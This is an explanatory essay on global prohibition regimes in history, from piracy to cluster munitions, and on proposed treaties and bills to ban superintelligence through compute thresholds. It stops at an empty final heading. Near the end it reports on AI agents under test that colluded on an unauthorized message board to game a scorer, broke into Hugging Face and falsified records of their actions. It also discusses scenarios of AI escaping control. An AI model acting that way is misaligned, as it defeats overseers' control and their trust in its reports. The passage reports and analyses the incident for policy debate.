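# Global prohibition regimes and a ban on superintelligence development

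## Global prohibition regimes and the proposals to ban superintelligence

A global prohibition regime is the body of international norms, treaties, criminal laws and policing by which nearly all states forbid an activity. In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann used the term for the bans on piracy, slavery and drug trafficking, among others, and examined how such bans arise and what determines whether they succeed. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have drafted comparable bans on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is difficult to ban because nobody has built it and its definition varies between drafts.

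### Norms, regimes and criminal law

In the study of international relations, a norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, and those who break it can expect blame or punishment. A regime is the set of norms, rules and institutions that governs one field, such as trade or whaling. Nadelmann identified the regimes whose norms forbid the same conduct in both international law and the domestic criminal law of states. He included those against piracy, slavery, drugs, counterfeiting, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals.

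The regime against piracy lets any state seize and try people who rob ships on the high seas. The regime against the slave trade turned a lawful and well-financed branch of Atlantic commerce into a crime. The drug regime requires states to punish the making and selling of listed substances, except for medical and scientific use. In each case the treaty binds governments, and national statutes are needed to imprison offenders. But a smuggler may escape a national statute by crossing a border, and Nadelmann counted this limit on policing by a single country among the main reasons why states build such regimes.

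In arms control, by contrast, governments promise one another to limit what they themselves hold or build, as in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 or the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A government that cheats faces inspections, sanctions and the loss of the other side's restraint, rather than arrest. The two forms overlap in places. The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges its members to criminalize chemical weapons work by private persons, and Nadelmann's definition of a prohibition regime covers the conduct of states as well as individuals. Still, arms treaties mainly constrain ministries and armies, rather than the pirates, traders and traffickers that prohibition regimes mainly target.

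A ban on superintelligence would have to include both. Most of the developers are private companies, which are ordinarily subject to criminal law. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a position paper from the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China as firms that have publicly made superintelligence their goal. They also point out that if only the United States banned the work, an American company could move it to another country, such as the United Arab Emirates. Smugglers exploit borders in the same way, and the standard remedy is to make the act a crime everywhere.

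Criminal law alone would not constrain a government that wanted the technology for itself, or one that sheltered a company because it expected to profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without restricting other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but such short leads explain why every serious draft includes obligations between governments as well as rules for their citizens.

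### Training, compute and FLOP

The drafts regulate AI largely through the way developers make it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Each of these systems is a very large neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the automated process that sets the weights, in which a computer runs through a vast store of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Engineers train the system and then test what it can do, rather than writing its abilities line by line.

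Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run such a system. They measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total for training a language model at about six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would therefore take

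6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

This total is the number of operations performed, not the rate at which a chip performs them. A thousand chips that each complete 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than seven months to reach 10²⁵.

A training threshold is a number of operations above which a rule forbids training or requires a license for it. This appeals to legislators because developers know roughly how many operations a run will take before they start, and inspectors can estimate the number from the chips and the time used. But the drafts do not all count the same operations. The earliest treaty draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while the American bill of 2026 counts "integer or floating-point" operations of any kind. Developers now commonly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a court that read the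 treaty's definition literally might count almost none of their work.

### What the proposals would forbid

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted that treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). States would forbid human-level AI and superintelligence by name, with superintelligence defined as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". They would also forbid any system above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate systems above a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. Both prohibitions would cover military and civilian work. An international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

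In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a far shorter text calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher and colleagues quote its two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement declares a norm but leaves others to work out the law, including the threshold, penalties and enforcing body. The second condition is unusual because it lets the public keep the ban in place regardless of technical progress.

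Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, offered their agreement as one way to put that demand into practice. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than Miotti's "most or all". But their draft relies mainly on two compute thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition of states behind the agreement, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems.

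Unlike a plain compute cap, the MIRI draft also limits research. Better algorithms can make a model more capable without a larger training run, so the coalition would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the means of checking compliance. Scher and colleagues intend the arrangement to last until developers can proceed safely, which they think may take decades. They want it to take effect before anyone builds human-level systems able to automate AI research, because superintelligence could then follow within months or a few years.

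The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 is the most detailed attempt to write a ban into a single country's law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later; both went to committee. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would temporarily bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning "advanced" systems, or deploying unreleased ones. It generally defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The freeze would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and win approval before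 public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The ban on superintelligence is separate from this freeze and would be permanent. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system. A Hong Kong report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, says it would also cover owning or funding one. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions would face up to 20 years in prison, others would face a ten-year exclusion from the industry, and companies could lose the right to exist. The sponsors likened the prison term to existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. These are the tools of a prohibition regime in Nadelmann's sense. Such a regime also has an international half, which the bill addresses only by instructing the American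 government to seek agreements abroad.

Billy Perrigo (2026) reported in September that the United Kingdom, too, has a bill that would ban superintelligent AI (*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

Unlike the other proposals, the American bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Miotti, the Future of Life Institute and the MIRI researchers all describe a prohibition that could be lifted, because they object to building superintelligence before people know how to control it. A permanent ban treats the act as wrong or as too dangerous under any conditions, rather than as premature. This brings the American bill closer to the older prohibitions, since campaigners against the slave trade did not seek a temporary halt until the trade could be made safer.

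### A crime that nobody can recognise in advance

A ban on superintelligence has no object that officials can readily identify, as a customs chemist can identify heroin or a naval officer could see the captives aboard a slave ship. Developers discover a model's abilities by testing it after training, so they cannot know with certainty beforehand whether a given run will produce a superhuman model or only a very capable one. A prosecutor who had to prove superintelligence would have to wait until someone had built it, which is what the law is meant to prevent. The alternative criterion in the American definition, a system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", is no easier to apply, since no one could safely run the decisive test.

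Small changes in wording can also greatly change what a ban covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and even systems that someone could easily modify to do so. General-purpose models already in use arguably met that definition. The bill introduced twenty days later no longer covered systems that only match human performance. Its definition, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, required a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

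Drafters therefore ban something they can measure, usually training compute, as a proxy for the systems they fear. They choose compute because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Miotti called his thresholds "imperfect proxies" in the treaty text. Scher and colleagues set a low threshold because, they conceded, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities.

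DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, illustrates the difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares what would happen to a run of that size under four texts. One of them, S. 2938, is an earlier American bill on testing advanced AI. It does not ban training runs by size, but it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket.

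| Text | Threshold | A training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10²⁴ | Forbidden, along with possession and use of the resulting model |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | 10²⁴ | Forbidden if new; existing models stay in use |
| H.R. 10538 | 10²⁵ | Below the size that triggers the freeze |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Below the size of an "advanced" system |

DeepSeek-R1 is nowhere near superintelligent, but a threshold of 10²⁴ would forbid training another model of the same size, whether for medical research or for customer service. As a proxy, the threshold therefore forbids too much. Scher and colleagues openly accept this, reasoning that a threshold set too high could end in catastrophe, while one set too low only forgoes some benefits.

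If better methods cut the compute needed to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 to a tenth, the run would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the MIRI draft would allow it with approval. If they cut the original compute more than 400-fold, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP and need no approval, although the model would be just as capable as the one the rule had once forbidden. Better methods would also reduce the compute needed for far more dangerous models, and for those the compute threshold would forbid too little.

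Improvements on this scale have happened, at least for small models. Leahy and Alfour cite figures from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. This overstates the fall in the FLOP required, because part of the saving comes from cheaper and faster chips, and a small model from 2019 may not be representative of frontier models. Still, it shows that a fixed FLOP limit cannot remain adequate for long.

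Most of the drafters plan to adjust the compute threshold over time. Miotti's treaty provides for a review at least once a year, and he expected that dangerous systems would need less compute over time, partly because of techniques discovered after training, such as better prompting. However, each cut in the threshold would bring more harmless work under the ban. The MIRI draft's limits on research target the advances that reduce compute needs, but they create a second definition problem, because a method that makes training more efficient helps a hospital's small model as much as a frontier laboratory's large one. It is far easier to write a limit on operations into a statute than to define the difference between those two uses.

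The American bill also uses abilities as a proxy. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions. A list of abilities does not become outdated when training gets cheaper. But as with the main definition, testers can find an ability only in a model that someone has already trained. The list could also cover systems well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted the word "deceive".

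Leahy and Alfour think any country can sensibly ban superintelligence on its own, but they would restrict its precursors, including chips, data centres and present-day models, only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, because the precursors have large military, scientific and commercial value. The distinction is sound, since a country that bans only superintelligence itself gives up nothing it now has. But it cannot apply that ban until too late. To make the ban enforceable, it must also restrict the precursors, which its companies sell and its armed forces use.

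## The five stages by which an activity becomes globally prohibited

Governments have several times outlawed a trade from which they and their merchants were making money. European monarchs licensed sea raiders, the British government handed a slaving contract to a company, and colonial treasuries in Asia relied on opium. Later governments of the same countries made each of these activities a crime. Nadelmann compared such reversals and found that most follow a common order. The reading notes *Nadelman* (2008) reproduce his account of the "four or five stages":

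1. Most societies regard the activity as legitimate under certain conditions and for certain groups of people. States are often its main practitioners or sponsors.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs (people who campaign to have an accepted activity seen as wrong and banned) redefine it as an evil. Open government involvement gradually loses its legitimacy.
3. The campaigners press all states to suppress and criminalize the activity and to conclude international conventions against it.
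4. If they succeed, criminal laws and police action spread through much of the world, and international institutions and conventions coordinate them.
5. In some cases the activity shrinks greatly and persists only on a small scale in obscure places.

Nadelmann and the political scientist Peter Andreas returned to the scheme in their 2006 book *Policing the Globe*. *Banning Evil* (Garcia 2012) summarizes their version. While an activity is still normal, any limits on it come from bilateral treaties or political caution, not from moral objections. Later, both powerful governments and activists apply pressure, which ranges from diplomacy to military intervention. Even once there are treaties prohibiting the activity, some governments lack the will or the money to carry them out.

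Moving from the fourth stage, which is a legal achievement, to the fifth therefore requires the activity itself to decline. Nadelmann thought that whether this happens depends mainly on the nature of the activity and how well the police can act against it, and that new technology can change both.

### Piracy

Privateers did much the same work as pirates, but with a government's permission. A letter of marque allowed a private ship to capture enemy vessels in wartime and keep much of the proceeds. Elizabeth I of England took a share of the treasure that Francis Drake seized from Spain, and she knighted him in 1581. Privateering was a cheap way for a ruler with a small navy to make war, and many rulers ignored captains who kept raiding after the war ended.

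England turned against the raiders as its trade grew and its merchants came to have more to lose than gain from robbery at sea. Henry Morgan's career spans the change. He sacked Panama in 1671, after England and Spain had made peace, and the English government arrested him to placate Spain. It then knighted him and sent him back to Jamaica as lieutenant governor, where he helped to prosecute pirates. Jurists had long called pirates enemies of all mankind, but merchants and naval ministries mostly filled the role that Nadelmann's scheme assigns to moral entrepreneurs.

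European navies then enforced the ban abroad. The rulers of Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli still sponsored corsairs, who seized European ships and enslaved their crews. A British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers in 1816, and France conquered the city in 1830.

Privateering, or licensed raiding in wartime, remained lawful until 16 April 1856, when seven European powers signed the Declaration of Paris after the Crimean War. Historian Jan Lemnitzer's *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* describes the Declaration as a package deal in which Britain accepted wider trading rights for neutral ships, contrary to centuries of its own practice, in return for the abolition of privateering. Britain had the United States in mind, since American plans for any war with Britain relied heavily on privateers. The signatories left the Declaration open for every other state to join, which was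 new in international law.

The United States, which had a small navy and a large merchant fleet, refused to give up privateers unless the Europeans stopped capturing private property at sea altogether. The naval historian Crawford dates the formal end of this policy to the American ratification of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, under President Kennedy. Nobody remarked on it at the time, because privateering had died out long before. By then, unlicensed piracy had shrunk to a few badly governed coasts. It can revive where such a coast lies beside a busy shipping lane, as it did off Somalia around 2010.

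### The slave trade

For most of the seventeenth century and the first half of the eighteenth, the Spanish Crown relied on contractors to supply slaves to its American colonies. The contract, known as the asiento, was valuable enough that states negotiated over it. Britain won it for thirty years in the 1713 peace of Utrecht, with a quota of 4,800 enslaved Africans a year, and the British government passed it to the South Sea Company.

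Quakers, a dissenting Protestant sect, made up most of the London committee that began the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787. Thomas Clarkson, its chief investigator, gathered testimony from sailors in the slaving ports, and the committee circulated a diagram of captives packed into the hold of the ship *Brookes*. In 1792 Parliament received about 500 petitions with close to 400,000 signatures, but the House of Lords blocked abolition. In 1806 the abolitionists won a partial ban by presenting it as a war measure, since it stopped British ships from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. The full ban followed in 1807.

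A British ban alone left the slave trade to Britain's competitors, so West Indian planters now joined the abolitionists in wanting other countries to stop. In 1814 the British government signed a peace treaty that let France continue the trade for five more years. Campaigners responded with petitions carrying about 750,000 signatures, and ministers went to the Congress of Vienna under orders to get a better agreement. The powers there declared the trade repugnant to humanity but set no date for ending it.

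Britain spent the next decades filling this gap with bilateral treaties, some of which it paid for. The treaties allowed British warships to search suspected slave ships under foreign flags and set up courts with judges from both countries to condemn the ships. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, calls the treaties a linchpin of the effort. The United States refused such searches until 1862, when Lincoln's government, at war with the slave states, agreed to them. The Atlantic slave trade ended within a few years.

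The broadest treaty against the slave trade, the Brussels Act of 1890, came more than twenty years after the Atlantic trade had all but disappeared. Seventeen states agreed to pass penal laws against slave raiding and transport, and to cooperate against the trade that continued inside Africa and across the Indian Ocean. The Act also served the colonial powers, which could present their occupation of Africa as a campaign against slavers.

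### Drugs

Britain's role in the nineteenth-century opium trade was roughly the one it had earlier played in the slave trade. Buxton (2008), in *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime*, reports that opium exports from British India rose from 127 tonnes in 1800 to 6,372 tonnes in 1857. These exports and taxes on sales inside India together supplied 11 percent of the administration's revenue. China's moral objection to the trade had little effect because its government could not defend its ports. British merchants smuggled opium in despite Chinese bans in 1729 and 1799, and China had to legalize the drug after losing two wars.

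Christian campaigners in Britain and India attacked the opium trade for more than thirty years before the United States took any interest. In 1906 the House of Commons called it morally indefensible, and a year later Britain agreed to reduce Indian exports in steps if China cut its own poppy growing.

The United States had little stake in the opium trade and, as Buxton explains, little power to regulate it at home, because the constitution left policing to the states. The first state laws, in the 1870s and 1880s, targeted Chinese immigrants. American policy changed after 1898, when the country took the Philippines from Spain, which had run an opium monopoly there. Missionaries in the Philippines wanted the drug gone, and Washington hoped that opposing it would win favor in China. The United States convened the powers at Shanghai in 1909 and pressed for complete prohibition. Buxton quotes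 a historian who said this stance "required little sacrifice from Americans" while demanding great changes from everyone else. The Dutch ran 1,065 opium shops in Java alone, and opium sales brought in 53 percent of the revenue of British Malaya.

The Shanghai meeting produced only recommendations. The Hague convention of 1912 was binding, but many states delayed ratifying it, including Germany, which had a large pharmaceutical industry. The victors of the First World War then added a clause to the peace treaties so that any state ratifying the peace also ratified the drug convention. The League of Nations ran the system between the wars, and the United Nations then took over. The Single Convention of 1961 merged most of the earlier treaties and extended control to the growing of coca and cannabis. By 2005, according to Buxton, 180 states had joined it. The sociologist Levine wrote in 2002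 that every country criminalized producing and selling cannabis, cocaine and opiates, except for limited medical uses.

The drug regime stopped at this fourth stage. Its legal coverage was already almost complete, so further treaties could add little. Buyers kept paying, producers could work in many places with simple means, and neither had any reason to report the trade to the police.

Opium is a partial exception. Buxton puts world production at the start of the twentieth century at about 41,600 tonnes a year, most of it in China, and output has never come near that level again. But China's share fell chiefly because the Communist government eradicated the crop in the 1950s through mass campaigns and harsh punishment, while that government was outside the United Nations. Growers in Burma and later Afghanistan then supplied heroin to the rest of the world.

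### Alcohol and prostitution

Alcohol never came under a global prohibition regime, although feeling against it was stronger than feeling against opium. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, temperance had become a mass movement of the American middle class by the mid-1830s, closely allied with the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. It was the largest lasting middle-class movement of the century. Its supporters taught that drink in any form was evil, and they even won a treaty provision in the Brussels Act of 1890, which restricted imports of spirits across a wide belt of Africa. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, and Finland, Norway and Iceland also had bans.

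Nadelmann observed that norms that grow into global prohibitions usually mirror the criminal laws of the states that dominate international society and concern activities that cross borders. Alcohol did cross borders. Courtwright notes in *A Short History of Drug Policy* that European expansion made spirits, tobacco and other drugs into global products. But most of the dominant states did not want to ban alcohol. According to D+C, a magazine on development policy, Europeans had been drinking for millennia and found the idea of a ban absurd. Wine exporters also had money at stake. Spain threatened to stop buying Icelandic fish unless Iceland admitted Spanish wine, and Iceland gave way in 1922. When the United States repealed its own ban in 1933, the campaign for a global ban lost the only great power that supported it.

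Poor results at home do not fully explain the repeal. Nadelmann later granted, in *Nadelmann's Response*, that American prohibition had almost certainly helped to reduce drinking, particularly among people on low incomes. Harp (2010), in *Globalization of the U.S. Black Market*, considers drug prohibition just as much a failure and far more violent, yet Americans went on supporting it. The drug ban survived although it had suppressed much less than promised. Whether a regime lasts is thus a separate matter from whether it works.

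Campaigners against prostitution succeeded only where the activity crossed a border. Allain (2017) traces the first treaties, an agreement of 1904 and a convention of 1910, against what their drafters called the "White Slave Traffic", a term he finds openly racist. The League of Nations added a convention on the traffic in women and children in 1921. *League of Nations and the Moral Recruitment of Women* credits it with helping to perfect a global prohibition regime against trafficking for prostitution. These treaties punished recruiters but left each country free to license brothels. Some campaigners, mostly feminists, blamed licensed brothels for the traffic, while many conservative reformers were willing to work with the officials who ran the licensing.

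A United Nations convention of 1949 went further and required its members to punish anyone who profits from another person's prostitution. The United States, Britain and Germany did not join. Prostitution itself lacked both of Nadelmann's features, because the leading states shared no law against it and most of it takes place within one country. Even the narrower ban on trafficking has had limited results. *The Global Prohibition Regime Against Trafficking in Persons* applies Nadelmann's term to the current treaties and tries to explain why.

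### How far the stages explain the outcome

Nadelmann drew his scheme mainly from bans that became global, which limits its use for prediction. Campaigns that fail early leave no treaty and attract few historians, so nobody can tell from the successful bans what share of the practices reformers denounced were eventually banned worldwide. Nadelmann did study failures and identify what they lacked, and he presented the fifth stage as one that only some regimes reach. The scheme can help locate where a campaign has stalled, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the campaign is to advance.

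A second criticism is that the stages may merely describe how a dominant state gets its way, since Britain led the campaign against the slave trade and the United States led the one against drugs. In *The global drug prohibition regime*, Ditry (2017) attributes drug prohibition to decisions by a group of powerful states, above all the United States, and its survival partly to institutional inertia. Andreas and Nadelmann concede much of this. According to Smith's *Book Review*, they hold that the United States has largely been able to impose its criminal justice preferences on other countries since the Second World War.

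But power does not explain why Britain, the dominant state, wanted to ban the slave trade. Britain was the leading slaving nation when its Quakers began to petition against the trade, which was still profitable. Martinez argues that the people and nations who ended it had come to see it as an unconscionable violation of human rights, and that they acted even when it meant great losses for themselves. Strong states also have not always prevailed. The United States failed to spread its ban on alcohol to other countries, and most of the world gave up privateering over its objections.

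Garcia's study of cluster munitions can be used to test both criticisms, because the case came after Nadelmann's article and the dominant power opposed the ban. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians later, much like landmines. Before 2008, Garcia writes, no treaty restricted their production, use or transfer, and all the major military powers kept them. In the summer of 2006, Israel fired as many as four million bomblets into Lebanon, and up to a million did not explode. The outcry shifted the debate from the weapons' military usefulness to their harm to civilians. Belgium had already passed a ban that year. When arms talks in Geneva failed in November, Norway invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 46 of them met in Oslo the following February.

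In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which entered into force in August 2010. Garcia gives much of the credit to a coalition of about 200 organizations and to the Red Cross. The coalition's campaigners lobbied delegates throughout the final conference in Dublin. Negotiators also left the technical definitions until last, so that states would first settle what harm they wanted to prevent.

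The order of events fits Nadelmann's first four stages well, and it shows that a coalition of smaller states can reach the treaty stage without a dominant power. Garcia found the scheme only partly useful because it emphasizes criminal law, which she thought was perhaps still absent from this ban. But the convention obliges its members to impose criminal penalties, so the fit is closer than she allowed. Her own explanation adds two factors that the stages leave out: the campaigners could build on the laws of war, which nearly all states had accepted, and they could copy the 1997 landmine treaty.

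The fifth stage did not follow. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil, all large producers or holders of cluster munitions, did not join the convention. Garcia expected the stigma to restrain them too, and wrote in 2012 that no country with moral ambitions was likely to use the weapons again. Russia has used them widely in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has also used them. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. The countries outside the convention could ignore it because they made the weapons themselves. A treaty on superintelligence without the United States and China would have the same weakness, since the leading developers work there.

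A sequence of stages does not show that one stage causes the next. Friedrichs, in *International Drug Prohibition*, observes that people in many times and places have disapproved of narcotics without doing anything coercive about them. He thinks coercion requires a formal regime that lists the forbidden substances and acts. Colson doubts the next link, suggesting that both supporters and critics of the drug conventions may be wrong to assume that the treaties spread a single criminal policy around the world. E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* outlines a rival model, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, that divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. They propose that the cascade occurs because, once enough states have accepted a norm, others follow in order to be seen as respectable. But this does little to explain why the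 forbidden activity itself declines.

Answering the objection requires tracing the causes within each case, which historians can do for the slave trade. Brazil outlawed the import of slaves in 1831, under a treaty with Britain, but barely enforced the law. In 1849 traders landed more than 50,000 Africans there. In 1850 British warships began to seize slavers inside Brazilian harbors, and Brazil passed a stronger law and enforced it. By 1851 the number had fallen to a few thousand. The decline followed so quickly that force, and the Brazilian government's response to it, must have been the main cause. The earlier campaign mattered because it kept the ships on patrol. In March 1850 members of Parliament who thought the squadron wasted money moved to withdraw it, and the House of Commons rejected the motion.

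## Self-protection, moral conviction and power as reasons for a ban

Nadelmann found two kinds of motive, which he called inducements, behind global prohibitions. The first is practical, since neither one state's police nor two states working together can stop some cross-border crimes. Merchants who wanted pirates hanged, for example, were defending their own cargoes. The second is moral and emotional, and brings no political or economic advantage. The members of Parliament who kept the British squadron stationed off Brazil in 1850, for example, were not defending their own constituents from slavers. Among the moral and emotional motives, Nadelmann listed religious belief, humanitarian sentiment, conscience, paternalism, prejudice and the urge to convert others.

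He also put fear on the second list, which makes the two lists harder to tell apart. A frightened government may be facing a real threat or acting on prejudice, as American states did when they passed opium laws aimed at Chinese immigrants.

Self-protection and moral conviction rarely lead to a ban without power behind them, since the norms that spread usually mirror the criminal laws of the dominant states. *Governing Guns, Opposing Opium* (Efrat 2008) explains the role of power by studying goods that governments have put under international control while trade in general became freer, such as drugs, small arms and looted antiquities. Efrat counted twelve by 2008. In each case some countries profit from the trade and others bear the harm. Controls are supported by governments whose own countries suffer and by those whose citizens press them to care about harm abroad. Governments acting for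 the arms makers, drug exporters or antiquities dealers resist. Efrat does not assume that the two sides share an interest, and argues that powerful supporters coerce the rest, while powerful opponents prevent an agreement.

### From piracy to whaling

Prohibitions differ in how much they rest on each motive. The ban on piracy rests mostly on self-protection, because every trading state had ships to lose. The same is true of the ban on counterfeiting. In 1925 the Dutch police caught a Hungarian officer with forged French banknotes, and the investigation led to the head of Hungary's national police. France took the matter to the League of Nations, and the resulting 1929 convention obliged its members to punish forging foreign money as severely as forging their own. Governments did not need to be persuaded on moral grounds, because each issued money that a foreigner could copy.

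Self-protection can lead even enemies to cooperate. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, hijackers took dozens of American airliners to Cuba. In 1973 Cuba and the United States, which had no diplomatic relations, agreed that each would return or punish hijackers. Cuba had its own reason to agree, since its planes and boats could be hijacked too.

The case for banning the slave trade was mostly moral. The trade did not endanger the British public, and Martinez calls slavery the cornerstone of the Atlantic economy in the first decade of the nineteenth century. The case against whaling became more moral over time. The governments that set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 wanted to keep enough whales alive for the industry. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Some populations have since recovered, but the ban remains, largely because many member states now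 object to killing whales at all. Norway never accepted the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

Drugs are a mixed case, because most of the states that signed the Hague convention of 1912 thought recreational drug use "both morally and tangibly harmful", according to Sweenie's *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony* (2014). Moral disapproval has helped the ban survive its poor results. Smith reports that Andreas and Nadelmann expected the ban to last because of its "symbolic allure" as a way of expressing disapproval. Sweenie gives more weight to American power, which she thinks can sustain a norm long after people have stopped believing it works.

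A self-protective ban needs only a shared belief that the activity is dangerous, not a common religion or ideology. It weakens if that belief fades, or if one state decides it can profit from the activity and escape the harm. A moral ban can outlast its usefulness, because its supporters think the act is wrong regardless of the results. But it has to win people over in every major state, and a few unpersuaded countries can continue the activity, as the whaling nations have.

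### Superintelligence as a shared danger

The proposed ban on superintelligence is mostly self-protective, like the bans on piracy and hijacking. Its supporters mainly argue that it would protect everyone, including the countries that gave up the technology. Unlike the merchants who had lost ships to pirates, they are asking governments to act on a harm that has not yet happened.

Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, makes the argument in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Its premises are that superintelligent systems could escape human control, that the harm would reach every state, and that no state could prevent it alone.

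The best-documented evidence on escape from control dates from July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using a computer on its own. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 of them on hacking problems, each in a separate computing environment meant to isolate it from the others. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

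Greenblatt (2026) summarized the investigators' findings. The agents set up an unauthorized message board and used it to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents deliberately falsified part of the record of their actions, though the falsifications the investigators saw were obvious trial runs.

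The attack is good evidence that present systems can ignore the limits set for them and organize in large numbers to do so, but much weaker evidence that they would seize power. The agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

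By OpenAI's own figure, reported by Defense One (2026), the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up that ChatGPT users get. Even at that lower rate, break-ins can happen if enough agents are running. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".

The premise requires a loss of control that people cannot reverse. A skeptic could accept all these findings and still reject it, arguing that developers can study such failures and train the next system to avoid them. But this works only if people notice and survive each failure, and a system far more capable than its overseers might prevent both. The July attack cannot settle that disagreement, because the agents were not superintelligent and were not trying hard to hide from people.

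Miotti defends the second premise, that the harm would reach every state, by saying that swarms of superintelligent systems could overpower governments and their security services. If people did lose control of such systems for good, borders would offer little protection. But lesser failures may stay local, as the attack on Hugging Face did. And if developers keep control, the danger is no longer shared, because one country would own an enormously powerful tool and the others would have to fear that country. This is the situation Efrat describes, and the country that owned the tool would have strong reasons to resist a ban.

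The third premise, that no state can prevent the harm alone, has support from outside the campaign. Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's top diplomat, warned that countries cannot "go it alone". Berliner Zeitung describes the same problem among companies, where a developer that falls behind loses customers, capital and staff to its rivals. In July more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to work with other states on tools for slowing AI development if necessary.

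For now, though, a deal between the United States and China might be enough. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if both stopped, it would take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. Nadelmann's first inducement applies where bilateral measures fail, so the case for a global ban gets stronger as more countries acquire the chips and the skills. But by then an agreement would also need more members.

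### Whether fear is enough

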